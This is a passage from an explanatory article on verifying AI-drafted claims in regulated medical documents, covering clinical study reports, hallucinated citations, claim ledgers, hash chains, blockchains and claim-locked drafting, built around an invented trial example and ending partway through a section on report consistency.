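# Verifying claims in AI-assisted regulated medical writing: evidence records, source links and citation checks

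## Regulated medical documents and how their claims have been checked

Regulated medical documents describe medical products and must follow a regulator's rules on content. They include the report of a single clinical trial, the summaries in an application to sell a drug, the safety reference that trial doctors use, and the advertisements that appear once the drug is on the market. Regulators and doctors rely partly on these documents when they approve and prescribe drugs, so drug companies have long recorded the source of each statement and had a second person check it. Since about 2023, they have also drafted some of these documents with language models, which are programs that generate text. A language model can write a page of results in seconds, but somebody still has to check that trial data or published evidence supports each statement.

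### The documents, their writers and their readers

The clinical study report (CSR) is the full account of one trial's methods and results, intended for regulators. Medical writers draft it with statisticians and physicians from the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. Its format comes from ICH, the council through which drug regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and other regions agree on common technical requirements. ICH's *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1995), known as E3, describes a report that combines the clinical and statistical accounts and includes enough individual patient data for an authority to repeat the critical analyses. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), the international standard for conducting trials, still refers sponsors to E3 for the reports in a marketing application. Agency assessors are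 the main readers of these reports but no longer the only ones. According to Hamilton's *Regulatory Public Disclosure* (2025), since April 2025 the European Medicines Agency's policy on publishing clinical data has covered all the clinical data that companies submit with new marketing applications.

Such an application usually contains many CSRs and summaries of them. FDA's *M4E(R2): The CTD — Efficacy* (2017), the American regulator's edition of the common format, distinguishes two kinds of summary. The Clinical Summary gives a detailed factual account of the findings across trials. The Clinical Overview, generally about 30 pages, interprets those findings by setting out the strengths and limits of the trials and weighing benefits against risks. The sponsor's writers, clinicians and regulatory staff produce both for regulators.

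The investigator's brochure is written for the doctors who run the trial and their staff. It collects what the sponsor knows about the drug from laboratory, animal and human studies, so that doctors can judge the trial's risks and look after its participants. ICH makes the sponsor responsible for the brochure, calls for a review at least once a year, and expects a medically qualified person to take part in writing it. The brochure also lists the adverse reactions that the sponsor already expects. When a patient has a serious reaction, this list helps determine whether the sponsor is legally required to send the regulator an expedited report, so an omission from it can change what the regulator learns and how soon.

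Promotional material covers advertisements, sales brochures, product websites and the slides that sales representatives show to doctors. Marketing staff and outside agencies write it for doctors, pharmacists and, where the law allows, patients. Its claims mostly rest on published papers and the approved product label, whereas the results in a CSR rest on the sponsor's own tables.

### From a patient's record to a sentence

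An invented trial shows how a number gets into a document. In it, 240 patients took a drug and 238 took a placebo. Twelve patients on the drug (5.0%) and nine on placebo (3.8%) had a serious adverse event. ICH defines an adverse event as serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect; other important medical events generally count as well. Seriousness is different from severity, and a CSR lists the two in separate columns. For example, a severe migraine that a patient manages at home is not ordinarily a serious adverse event.

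Suppose one of the twelve went into hospital with pneumonia. The hospital's admission note is the source record, the original entry from which all later records derive. Staff at the trial site copy the event into a case report form, an electronic form that collects the data the trial plan calls for. The sponsor then arranges the data from all sites in a standard layout, the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), from the nonprofit standards body CDISC. The pneumonia takes up one row of the adverse events dataset, where a column named AESER holds a "Y" for serious. FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) also asks why the event was serious, in this case hospitalisation, and notes that sponsors frequently leave the reason out even when they have collected it. The same guide describes applications in which one patient's identifier had extra zeros in some datasets, so a computer could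 no longer match her records. Errors with this identifier often force sponsors to submit their data again.

SDTM data record what happened, but their format doesn't suit every calculation, so statisticians build datasets in a second CDISC layout, the Analysis Data Model (ADaM). These hold derived facts, such as which treatment each patient actually received, whether she belongs in the safety analysis, and whether her event began after the first dose. Some of these facts depend on the trial's rule for counting events. A trial may count every event after the first dose, or only those up to a certain number of days after the last dose. FDA expects the sponsor to agree the rule with the agency and write it into the trial plan. If the pneumonia began six weeks after treatment ended, the table may show twelve patients or eleven, depending on the rule.

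A program then counts the patients and prints a table, one of the tables, figures and listings (TFLs) from which a writer works. ICH's format calls for the number of patients with each event in each group, and the rate. It counts patients: if the twelve had fifteen serious events among them, the figure for the drug group is still 12. The denominator is everybody who received at least one dose, so a person who joined the trial and never took the drug is not among the 240. From this table the writer makes a sentence:

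> Serious adverse events occurred in 12 of 240 patients (5.0%) on the drug and in 9 of 238 patients (3.8%) on placebo.

The sentence contains two claims, where a claim is a single statement that can be checked against evidence. Each claim includes a count, a denominator, a percentage, a treatment group and a category of event, and any of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

Sources disagree about whether the writer may add anything. Applied Clinical Trials' *How Medical Writing and Regulatory Affairs Professionals Can Embrace and Deploy Generative AI* (2025), by staff of Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and the software vendor Yseop, argues that remarks about "similar" or "higher" rates of adverse events are subjective and do not belong in a CSR. That is stricter than E3, under which the sponsor compares rates between groups and assesses what the serious events mean for the safety of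 the drug. In the example, the difference is 1.2 percentage points, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 points fewer events on the drug to 4.9 points more. From the same table, one writer could call these rates similar and another could call the drug's rate numerically higher. Such judgements are expected in the Clinical Overview, however, where FDA asks for any conclusions about whether the drug caused the events.

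### Quality control before AI

Companies have traditionally checked each step of this chain separately. First, monitors working for the sponsor compare the data from the trial sites with the source records. ICH accepts checks on a sample of the data, focusing on what matters most for patients' safety and the trial's result.

For the tables, ICH requires documented quality control of the statistical programming and outputs that a reader can trace to the program that made them, but it leaves the method to the sponsor. A common method is independent programming, in which two programmers write code separately from the same specification and compare their results. If one of them counts fifteen events instead of twelve patients, the mismatch reveals the error. The comparison will probably miss errors in the specification or data, such as a badly worded rule about late events or a pneumonia that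 nobody marked as serious, because both programs use the same specification and data.

The text needs its own check because a person can miscopy a correct table. According to Applied Clinical Trials, authors annotate each data-related statement with its source, and independent reviewers then compare the two. For the sentence above, a reviewer finds the table and the row for serious adverse events and compares the counts, denominators, percentages and group order. The article calls this checking a common bottleneck for submissions. In a survey of five global companies, getting from final TFLs to an approved CSR took 6 to 15 weeks, compared with 8 to 15 weeks in 2013, although that time also includes drafting and discussion.

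The article recommends putting fewer numbers in the text and referring the reader to the tables, so that there are fewer copied figures to check. Eight months later, Pickett and de Langsdorff (2025), two Yseop employees, one of whom also co-wrote the earlier article, instead favoured text that makes sense without the tables. They point out that software can now write long passages with accurate figures in seconds, and add that regulators' own AI systems may handle key figures better in sentences than in tables. They may be right about those systems, but their advice puts numbers back into the text, where each one has to be checked.

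Promotional claims follow a different process because most of their evidence is published. The writer gives each claim a reference and supplies the cited paper with the supporting passage highlighted. The draft then goes to medical, legal and regulatory review. The medical reviewer judges whether the cited data support the claim, the regulatory reviewer compares the claim with the approved label and the advertising rules, and the lawyer looks for wording that could mislead or expose the company to a lawsuit. For example, a slide based on a trial too small to rule out a doubling of the rate of serious adverse events might read "serious adverse events comparable to placebo (5.0% vs 3.8%)". Its numbers would pass any check, but the reviewers would argue about the word "comparable".

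### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are words or parts of words. In Pickett and de Langsdorff's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o splits the phrase "Learning the tech lingo" into five tokens. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic tests rate well. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Older drafting software follows fixed rules to insert values from data cells into prepared sentences. Pickett and de Langsdorff say this approach is completely accurate with data, but it needs an extensive knowledge base and so usually serves one specific task. Some products combine both approaches.

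A language model can fluently state false things because it produces likely text, which is not always true. After the words "serious adverse events occurred in 12 of", a model that has the trial's table in its input will very probably continue with "240". Without the table, it will either decline to answer or produce a plausible number such as 200, 238 or 250. It can also invent references. Surnames, journal titles, years and page ranges follow regular patterns, so a model can combine them into a citation that looks ordinary but matches no publication. The usual word for such false output is "hallucination". Training models to admit doubt helps, but a false sentence can have the same grammar and confident tone as a true one, so a reader cannot tell from the prose alone whether the model took a figure from a table or generated it because it was plausible.

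In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the source documents into short passages, searches for the ones relevant to the request, and adds them to the model's input along with the instruction to write. One reason for selecting passages is that a submission can be far longer than the amount of text a model can take in at once, which Pickett and de Langsdorff put at perhaps a few hundred pages. The model can then copy 240 from the table, and the software can record which passage it supplied. But retrieval can also introduce errors. It may return a table from an interim analysis, or separate a table from the footnote that defines its population. Software also has difficulty with the merged headings and indentation that show which number belongs to what in clinical tables, so a figure from the placebo column can end up in the sentence about the drug.

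### Existence, support and truth

If a generated draft cites a source for the sentence about serious adverse events, one check is whether that source exists. A citation to a journal article that was never published is a fabricated reference. A writer with the paper open on her desk seldom had reason to check for this in her own work, but generated text needs the check every time. It is also the easiest check, since a catalogue or a list of the trial's tables will often show whether the source exists.

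Checking whether the source supports the claim takes more work, because somebody has to read the source. The cited table may be real but report severe events when the sentence is about serious ones, or it may give the 5.0% for a different group of patients. A citation is unsupported when its source is real but does not back the claim. Support also depends on the claim's wording, since the same table is good evidence for "12 of 240 patients" but poor evidence for "well tolerated".

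A claim can be false even when a real source fully supports it. If a thirteenth patient on the drug was hospitalized and the site never entered the event, the true figure is 13 of 240, or 5.4%, but the table, both programmers' outputs and the sentence all show 12. Comparing the sentence with its table will not reveal the missing patient, so somebody has to check the hospital's records, which include her admission. Conversely, a correct figure can have a citation to the wrong table or to a paper that does not exist.

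## Records that tie each claim to its evidence

In *Don’t Make AI Smarter. Make It Traceable*, Pandey (2026) imagines an inspector who points to one sentence in a drug application and asks where it came from. If a language model wrote the passage after reading fifty manufacturing records, he argues, nobody can realistically answer, even if a person reviewed the text. A human writer's source annotations would answer the question, provided somebody kept the annotated draft. A claim ledger is a more durable version of those annotations, a database with one entry per claim. Each entry lists the claim's evidence, the source version, the checks and the approvals. Because the entries have a fixed structure, a program can search them and compare them with the current sources.

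### What an entry contains

Here is an entry for the running example's first claim, which is about patients on the drug. The trial and the details in the entry are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | SAE-001, version 1: "Serious adverse events occurred in 12 of 240 patients (5.0%) on the drug." |
| Conditions | Patients who received at least one dose; events from first dose to 30 days after last dose |
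| Source location | Table 14.3.2, row "Any serious adverse event", column "Drug" |
| Source version | Final tables, run of 2 March 2026 |
| Source hash | 4c1e…a907 (a short fingerprint of the file) |
| Author | Language model, with its version and settings; medical writer as editor |
| Checks | Program: 12 and 240 match the table; 12 ÷ 240 = 5.0%. Second writer, 5 March: source supports claim |
| Approval | Sponsor's physician, 9 March 2026 |
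| Status | Approved |

The record gives the row and column because a trial's tables can run to thousands of pages, and a reviewer who gets only a file name has to repeat the writer's search. It states the conditions because 12 is the right count only under one rule for late events. It includes the model's version so that the company can find every claim that version drafted if it later discovers that the version tends to mix up columns. The checker's version matters for the same reason. AutoPaper, a drafting system in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), stores the version of the checking software with each sentence.

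Designers differ on how much else to store. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), a design for financial work and general question answering, gives each claim a status, linked evidence and an owner. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) also sets how strongly the writer may word the claim. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI agents that coordinate patient care, adds the degree of uncertainty and any conflicting evidence. Medical writers would benefit from recording conflicting evidence too, because if an entry lists only the table that agrees with a sentence, the reviewer has to find the one that disagrees herself.

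*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how AI agents answer questions, comes with a ledger that maps every numeric claim in the paper to a file and a line. A program confirmed that each cited cell matches the stored table, but independent human sign-off of the rows was still pending when the paper came out. In other ledgers, too, the automatic fields will probably be complete long before the ones that people fill in.

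A status such as "supported" is also only as reliable as whoever or whatever assigned it. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, gave an AI agent 2,335 claims from three public fact-checking collections, each with a packet of evidence. The agent had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, failed to establish it, or was mixed. It chose the right label for 68% of claims; labelling everything "supported" would have scored 39%. It sent back to the author 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that should not have been marked "supported", which would help a writer. But it marked the other 165 as supported, along with 605 that were, so about one in five of its "supported" labels were wrong. Many of the claims were broad statements about politics or climate, and a figure such as "12 of 240" is much easier to check. Still, a reader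 of the ledger needs to see whether a person, a program or a model made the judgement.

### When the source table changes

Suppose the trial's clinical study report contains 2,000 claims. Two weeks after the approval, a monitor finds a thirteenth patient who had the event, which the site never entered. The site corrects its data, the statisticians rerun the tables, and the row now shows 13 of 240 patients, or 5.4%.

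The ledger software calculates the fingerprint of the new table and compares it with the one in each entry. If 40 claims cite this table, all 40 stop matching, and the software changes their status from "approved" to "source changed". A program then rereads the cited cells and finds that the values are unchanged for 37 claims. The values have changed for SAE-001 and the two claims that repeat its number in the synopsis and the discussion. The writer drafts version 2 of these three claims, the checks run again, and the physician signs again. Version 1 of each stays in the ledger with a link to its replacement and the reason for the change. Without the ledger, somebody would have to look for the old number in 2,000 claims, and could easily correct the results section but miss the synopsis.

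Statistical programs often print the run date at the foot of each table, so a rerun changes every file's fingerprint and sets off false alarms even if no result has changed. If the ledger also stores the cell values, reviewers can rule out most of these alarms by comparing the values.

Claims that rest on other claims are harder. A sales slide that calls serious events "comparable to placebo" may cite the CSR rather than the table, so the software will find it only if somebody linked the slide's claim to SAE-001. Even then, a person has to decide whether "comparable" still holds now that the gap between the groups has grown from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

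An interpretation can also go out of date while the data stay the same. *MedBeads* (2026), a design for patient records, therefore stores facts permanently but gives version numbers to the rules that interpret them. If a 2027 guideline moves the threshold for kidney risk, a creatinine result from 2025 should not change, but what it means for the patient's medication might.

### Hashes and append-only storage

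The fingerprint in the entry is a hash, a short string calculated from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string. SHA-256, the usual hash function, gives 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes this to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. A reviewer who has the table and a trustworthy copy of its hash can therefore recalculate the hash to check whether this is the version the writer used.

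That protects the table, but somebody could still edit the ledger. In append-only storage, the software adds entries and never changes or deletes them, so a correction is a new entry. A hash chain makes violations of this rule visible. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes an open-source library that builds one. Each entry's hash covers its position in the sequence, its content and the hash of the entry before it:

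$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(n,\ \text{content}_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

For the running example, the chain might start like this:

1. Entry 1 records the drafted claim, "12 of 240", and gets the hash $h_1$.
2. Entry 2 records that the numbers match the table. It includes $h_1$, and its own hash is $h_2$.
3. Entry 3 records the physician's approval. It includes $h_2$, and its own hash is $h_3$.

If somebody later changes 12 to 11 in entry 1, the entry's content no longer produces $h_1$. If they replace $h_1$ as well, the new value doesn't match the copy inside entry 2, and so on down the chain. Nakrani had a program edit, reorder, delete or insert entries in 2,000 trials, and the verification caught every case. As he points out, the mathematics guarantees this result, so the trials mainly test his code. Recording an entry takes only about 22 microseconds, and verifying a chain of 100,000 takes 1.2 seconds.

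Someone can tamper with a plain hash chain undetected in two ways. They can cut entries off the end, because the shorter chain is still consistent. If they control the storage, they can also change entry 1 and recalculate every hash after it. Both methods fail if an outsider, such as an independent timestamping service, holds a recent copy of the latest hash. AuditWeave does not yet store the hash with an outsider, and Nakrani lists this as future work.

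### An unaltered record can still be wrong

An intact chain, checked against an outside copy of the latest hash, is strong evidence that nobody has changed the record since that copy was made, but it is no evidence that the record was right in the first place. Every hash for SAE-001 matched during the two weeks before the monitor found the thirteenth patient, even though the figure was wrong. If the drafting software had linked the claim to the row for severe events, the chain would have preserved that wrong link too. Nakrani's design explicitly assumes that the chain shows what somebody recorded, which may not be what happened.

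A company could also, in principle, create a whole ledger the night before an inspection, with plausible dates, and the chain would still verify. Depositing hashes outside the company as the work proceeds would make that much harder. *ClinGuard* does something similar within a single decision. It hashes the information available to the agent before the agent proposes an action, so that nobody can later claim the action was based on information that arrived afterwards.

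Pandey proposes that experts write and lock one approved report, and that the model cite only that report. An inspector who asks where a claim comes from then gets a section number and a signature date. But she can ask the same question about the approved report, and the answer will depend on how its writers checked it.

### Blockchains and ordinary audit trails

A blockchain is an append-only ledger copied across several parties' computers, which must agree on each new entry. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) lists blockchain events among the usual components of audit trails for regulated AI, alongside plain logs and databases. *SMART*, a scheme for documenting clinical AI models, puts hashes of the documentation on a blockchain so a hospital can check a downloaded copy without relying on the developer's word.

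Drug companies already have to keep audit trails. FDA's rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped records of who created, changed or deleted what, and new entries must not obscure old ones. Companies must also limit access to authorised people, and each signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The rule doesn't require hash chains, and an ordinary database with restricted access and logged changes can satisfy it.

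Such a database isn't protected from its own administrators, who may be able to edit both a record and its audit trail. A blockchain run by independent parties addresses this, as does the much cheaper step of sending the latest hash to an outsider every day. The regulator keeps its own copy of whatever the company submits, so a later change to the company's copy would show up in a comparison. The regulator's copy doesn't cover the history of drafts and checks before submission. A blockchain adds little protection for that history if the sponsor runs every computer in the network, because one company still controls all the copies.

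A blockchain is easier to justify when a sponsor, its contractors and several hospitals all write to one record and none of them trusts another to keep it. Even then, each could deposit its own hashes with a timestamping service. The case for using a blockchain in medical writing therefore looks weak, because cheaper methods also protect against later tampering and a blockchain does nothing about an entry that was wrong from the start. Part 11 covers who was entitled to sign and what the signature meant, which a hash chain alone does not.

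Any of these systems can also leak information. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures* warns that the length of a log record can be revealing, since a long one may indicate imaging data or lengthy clinical notes. It proposes making every record the same size.

### Precursors and a broader proposal

Most of the fields in a claim ledger predate language models. W3C, the body that sets web standards, publishes PROV, a common vocabulary for provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In the running example, the table and the claim are entities, drafting is an activity, and the model and the writer are agents, with the writer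 acting on behalf of the sponsor. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) treats each revision as a new entity linked to the old one, which is why the ledger keeps version 1 of SAE-001 alongside version 2.

PROV also distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a paint but never applies it, so she used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, retrieval-augmented generation software can record that it gave the model five passages, but this doesn't establish that the generated sentence came from any particular one. PROV has a relation for derivation but doesn't specify how to determine whether it holds.

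Nanopublications, which life sciences researchers began to develop around 2010, apply the idea to single statements. Each one packages an assertion, such as a link between a gene and a disease, with its provenance and a record of who published the package and when. A later convention puts a hash of the content in the web address, so anyone who follows the link can check that they have the original. Encoding a rate takes more work than encoding a gene–disease link, because the rate's population and counting rule require several connected statements.

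Marketing departments adopted a similar system for practical reasons. A claims library holds wording that medical, legal and regulatory reviewers have already approved, along with the supporting passages, the permitted uses and usually an expiry date. An agency can use a claim from the library and skip part of the review, and when the product label changes, staff can find every item that uses an affected claim. Reuse is risky because the new item may omit context that the reviewers saw. They may have accepted "comparable to placebo (5.0% vs 3.8%)" on a slide that also gave the size of the trial, and the same words may later appear on a web banner that doesn't. A cited paper can also be retracted while the approved claim remains in the library.

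*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes something like a ledger for all public information. Software would break documents into atomic claims and tag each with its context, whether it is new or repeated, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion. It would trace citations back to the original data, check for circular citation, and calculate a reliability score for each link. Readers could tap any claim to see its tree of citations. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but expects problems with cost and with errors building up as models process each other's output. The build-up of errors could be serious, because a model that gets each link right 95% of the time gets a chain of five links entirely right only 77% of the time.

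The proposal also seems to make most sense at a large scale, which makes it hard to start. Forethought suggests beginning in fields where reliable claims are crucial. Drug applications look like a good candidate because the sources are known, the chains from claim to source are short, and companies already pay people to trace them. An inspector would have little use for the reliability scores, though, since she can ask to see the table behind a claim.

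### Two ledgers for clinical evidence

*EviLedger* is the most thoroughly tested of the clinical designs. It turns guidelines, drug labels and events in patient records into short assertions, stores each permanently with a hash, and can reconstruct the evidence as it stood on an earlier date, so a hospital could see what the guidelines recommended on the day of a past decision. *TraceGraph*, which gives more detail, appears to describe the same system, since the test cases and main results are identical. The system uses 61 rules to check for contradictions, such as a drug that is both recommended and ruled out with no mention of different patient groups.

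The developers tested it on 2,000 guideline changes and 1,200 contradictions between sources, which two specialists in clinical data had labelled. The specialists agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *EviLedger* reached an F1 score of 94.2% for changes and 94.0% for contradictions. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases found. According to *TraceGraph*, recall was lower than precision, at 92.1% for changes and 90.6% for contradictions. The system therefore missed roughly one change in thirteen and one contradiction in eleven. These misses matter more here than false alarms because, without an alert, nobody would know to check.

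When a language model used the ledger as its memory, citations to outdated evidence fell from 14.7% to 1.2%, and unverifiable citations fell from 28.4% to 2.3%. In a six-month hospital pilot, the ledger found 5.5 times as many guideline changes that required action as manual monitoring did. Neither result shows whether doctors made better decisions.

A blinded audit, which is more informative for claim ledgers, found that the source passage supported 93.7% of the assertions the software had extracted. The other 6.3% were stored permanently with a valid hash and a link to a passage that did not support them. The developers timed the system with 78 million assertions; at the same error rate, nearly five million would be unsupported. The tests covered guidelines and labels, which are public and fairly uniform in style, but not a sponsor's own tables, so the scores may not carry over to CSRs.

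*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a system that would answer doctors' questions from a curated library and log every step. Each log entry would hold the time, the user and session, the question, hashes of the patient data, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, the passages and steps behind each claim, and an identifier for the answer. Only a hash of the entry would go onto a blockchain, which would be restricted to approved institutions because public blockchains are too slow for a clinic. The paper's example entry has no field for the model version or the result of a check. An investigator would want both after an error.

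Alu and Oluwadare have not tested their framework. They state that the design is conceptual, and their sepsis case is a walkthrough on paper. They plan to start with simulated questions, with and without the verification step, and then study 50 to 60 clinicians working with no AI, with an ordinary citing tool and with the new system. They also write that source verification is assured because every answer includes references, but this doesn't follow, since retrieval systems can attach the wrong citation, as they concede elsewhere. Pandey describes the untested framework in the present tense, under a heading about hospitals having got there first, so a reader could easily conclude that some hospital uses it. A support check on that passage would have shown that the cited article, though real, describes a system that nobody had built.

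### How finely to split a claim

Whoever builds a ledger has to decide what counts as one claim. The sentence in the running example became two claims, one for each treatment group. It could be split further into "the drug group had 240 patients", "twelve patients had serious adverse events" and "12 is 5.0% of 240". A program can check each of these instantly. But the second omits the treatment group and the 30-day limit, so a writer who finds it in a library might compare it with a count of events from a trial that stopped counting them at the last dose.

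*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a worked example that shows the benefit of splitting an answer into claims. An AI system recommends the blood thinner apixaban for a patient, and three guidelines support the recommendation. The software splits the answer into twelve claims and finds one that is wrong for this patient, which a check for supporting evidence alone would have missed. Her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is 22 mL/min, below the 25 mL/min that the example takes as the drug label's minimum for standard dosing.

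The software blocks the answer because contradicted claims make up 8% of it, above the 5% limit. One claim in twelve is about 8%, so the claims seem to count equally. If so, the same answer split into 21 claims, with the same mistake in one of them, would have scored under 5% and passed this check. The result therefore depends partly on how finely the software splits the text. A single contradicted statement about a patient's safety should be enough to block the answer.

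Large units cause a different problem. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agent did worst on claims with mixed evidence, labelling only 44 of 192 correctly. The evidence packet for these claims often supported one part and challenged another. Splitting the claims would resolve some of these cases, but not those where two sources disagree on the same point.

Splitting a passage into separate claims can also hide what it implies. "The patient took her first dose on Monday" and "she went into hospital with pneumonia on Thursday" may both be true and well sourced, but together they imply that the drug caused the pneumonia. Neither entry contains that claim, so nobody checks it. *ResearchLoop* (2026), a system for AI-assisted research, addresses a related problem by recording each claim's class and the evidence that class requires. A statement that a protocol stores hashes needs less evidence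 than a statement that hashes make research more reproducible. Similarly, the claim in a CSR that a drug was "well tolerated" would need more evidence than a count.

Some evidence suggests that recording the conditions is worth the extra effort. In *TraceGraph*, a step called scope alignment, which presumably matches assertions by patient group and circumstances, added 12.5 percentage points to the F1 score for guideline changes. For trial results, a sensible entry is probably one result with its treatment group, population and time window. A comparison would get its own entry, linked to both results. If the writer adds that the two rates were similar, the sentence about serious adverse events needs three entries, and only the one for the comparison calls for a medical judgement.

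## Drafting from linked sources

Drafting software can link each claim in a ledger to its source as it produces the text, so the writer doesn't have to annotate the draft by hand. How far a reviewer can trust these links depends largely on how much the language model decides. In the loosest designs, the model chooses the facts, numbers and wording. In the strictest, ordinary code fixes the facts and numbers first, and the model writes only the sentences that connect them.

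### Citations added after the text

In the loosest design, the model writes a passage and a second step looks for a source for each sentence. Suppose the model writes that serious adverse events occurred in 12 of 240 patients on the drug. A search through the trial's tables will probably find the right one, but the tables of severe events and interim results use nearly the same words, and either could rank first. Even a correct match shows only that a similar passage exists, and the model may never have had access to it.

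The search is also one-sided, because it looks for passages that resemble the sentence. If the model writes that the drug was "well tolerated", a search of a large literature will usually find a paper with similar wording. Papers with contrary findings won't turn up unless somebody searches for them too.

A well-formatted citation can also be wrong. *An end to end LLM pipeline for health economic technical reports* (2026) reports that a reference manager could import all of its system's citations without errors, but the bibliographic details were only 85–90% accurate on the first attempt.

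### Text written from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, the search comes before the drafting, and the model labels each sentence with a source passage. But the model predicts the label like any other text, so it can attach the label for passage 3 to a fact from passage 4 or from its training data. The label also covers a whole passage, so if passage 3 is a two-page table, the reviewer has to find the relevant row herself.

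In *InformGen*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a system that drafts consent forms, which explain a trial to people considering joining it. The system parses the trial plan and other source documents, drafts from them, and lets a person intervene. Its drafts complied almost completely with 18 rules the researchers derived from FDA guidelines. With manual intervention, more than 90% of the facts were accurate, compared with 57–82% for GPT-4o on its own. Some of that gain presumably came from the intervention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

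### Links to exact positions

Some model providers' interfaces return the exact position of the cited text. Each citation includes start and end character numbers in the source file, such as 48,210 to 48,262. Ordinary code then copies those characters from the file and highlights them on the reviewer's screen. The quotation is exact because the model didn't write it, and the reviewer can go straight to the right row.

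An exact quotation may not support the sentence that cites it. For example, if the model misreads a table's column headings, the link can highlight the correct row while the sentence swaps the two groups. Positions also apply to only one version of a file. If rerunning the tables adds a line near the top, every later position shifts, so the ledger has to store the file's hash along with the position.

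Links for numbers can go further back than the table. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that analyses a dataset and writes up the results. A reader can trace a number in the results section to a note in the appendix, then to a value in a table, the output file behind the table, and the lines of code that produced the file. In Narrativa's Clinical Atlas, a commercial tool for CSRs, clicking a number in the text brings up the matching data point in the table, according to IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Study Report Automation* (2026).

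The longer chain can reveal errors that a comparison with the table would miss. If the code counted fifteen events instead of twelve patients, the table and the text would both show 15, but a reviewer who followed the link would reach the line that did the counting. She would need to be able to read code and know what it should have counted. In data-to-paper, a model also wrote the code. According to Xi's (2026) summary of the results in *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts*, the system was reliable on simpler tasks, but human intervention remained critical as the data became more complex.

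### Templates

Older drafting software uses templates, which are prepared sentences with blanks for table values, instead of a language model. The numbers are correct if the table cells are correct and someone has matched each cell to the right blank. But a trial with three treatment groups or an unusual outcome needs new templates, and someone has to write and test each one.

Developers can reduce this work by letting the model choose what goes into the blanks. In this hybrid design, code still prints the sentence, so the wording and format stay the same, but the model may select a number from the wrong row or report different findings on different runs. Novo Nordisk's NovoScribe instead combines retrieval with expert-approved text and variables for the particular case. *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, published by Anthropic, which supplies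 the model, quotes a director at Novo Nordisk as saying that the tool cut writing times for CSRs by 90%.

### Claim-locked reporting

Except for templates that a program fills, all these designs let the model choose what the report states. *Provenance Before Prose*, published in August 2026, proposes removing that choice through claim-locked reporting, in which software fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and strength of wording before the model writes anything.

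The main example comes from brain scans of 428 people, 248 of them obese and 180 of normal weight. The researchers divided the brain into 246 regions and measured how closely activity rose and fell together in each of the 30,135 pairs of regions, or connections. In a statistical test corrected to limit the share of false positives, 10,041 connections differed between the two groups. Only 8 still differed after the researchers adjusted for body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height.

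The drop makes sense because BMI defines the groups: obese means 30 or more, and normal weight means under 25. Once the analysis includes each person's exact BMI, the group label adds almost nothing. Both numbers are correct, but a report that gives only the 10,041 suggests that obesity has an effect on the brain beyond what BMI already explains. The system handles the result in five steps:

1. The claim builder turns the statistical results into a claim ledger. It creates one claim that contains both counts and the 99.9% drop, with pointers to both analyses. It creates a claim only if every required field points to a result.
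2. The risk auditor compares the claim with a fixed list of known problems in this kind of research. It tags the claim as circular, because the group label comes from the variable that the analysis adjusts for. It cannot edit the claim.
3. The policy controller acts on the tag. It limits the claim to cautious language and bans the phrases "independent obesity effect" and "obesity-specific mechanism". It can weaken the permitted wording or block a claim, but it can never strengthen the wording.
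4. The renderer, which is ordinary code, prints the two counts and the direction of the change from the ledger.
5. The writer, a language model, adds short connecting paragraphs. Here it may write that the group label largely reflects variation in BMI. If its output lacks a required section, the software rejects the whole report.

With the hybrid template, the model could fill a blank with 10,041 and omit the 8. *Provenance Before Prose* treats the example as a test of reporting and draws no conclusion about obesity. That is wise, because the analysis has little power to separate a label from an adjustment variable when the two overlap this much.

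### The overlap measure

The researchers tested whether the same results lead to the same report. They generated each report several times with different random seeds, the starting values for the model's random choices, and compared the numbers in the text. Their measure, the Jaccard overlap, divides the count of numbers that two reports share by the count of different numbers in the two together:

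$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one draft about the running example contains the numbers 12, 5.0 and 3.8, and another contains 12, 5.0 and 9. They share two of the four distinct numbers, so the overlap is 50%. Numbers within 5% of each other count as equal, so 240 and 238 match even though they are the denominators of different groups, while 12 and 13 do not match.

The team compared seven methods, all with the same evidence and the same two models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each method produced 20 reports on brain scans from two groups of people and 800 short reports on 200 results from published clinical trials. For 120 of each method's trial reports, a reviewer checked whether the text reversed the result, for instance by reporting an increase as a decrease.

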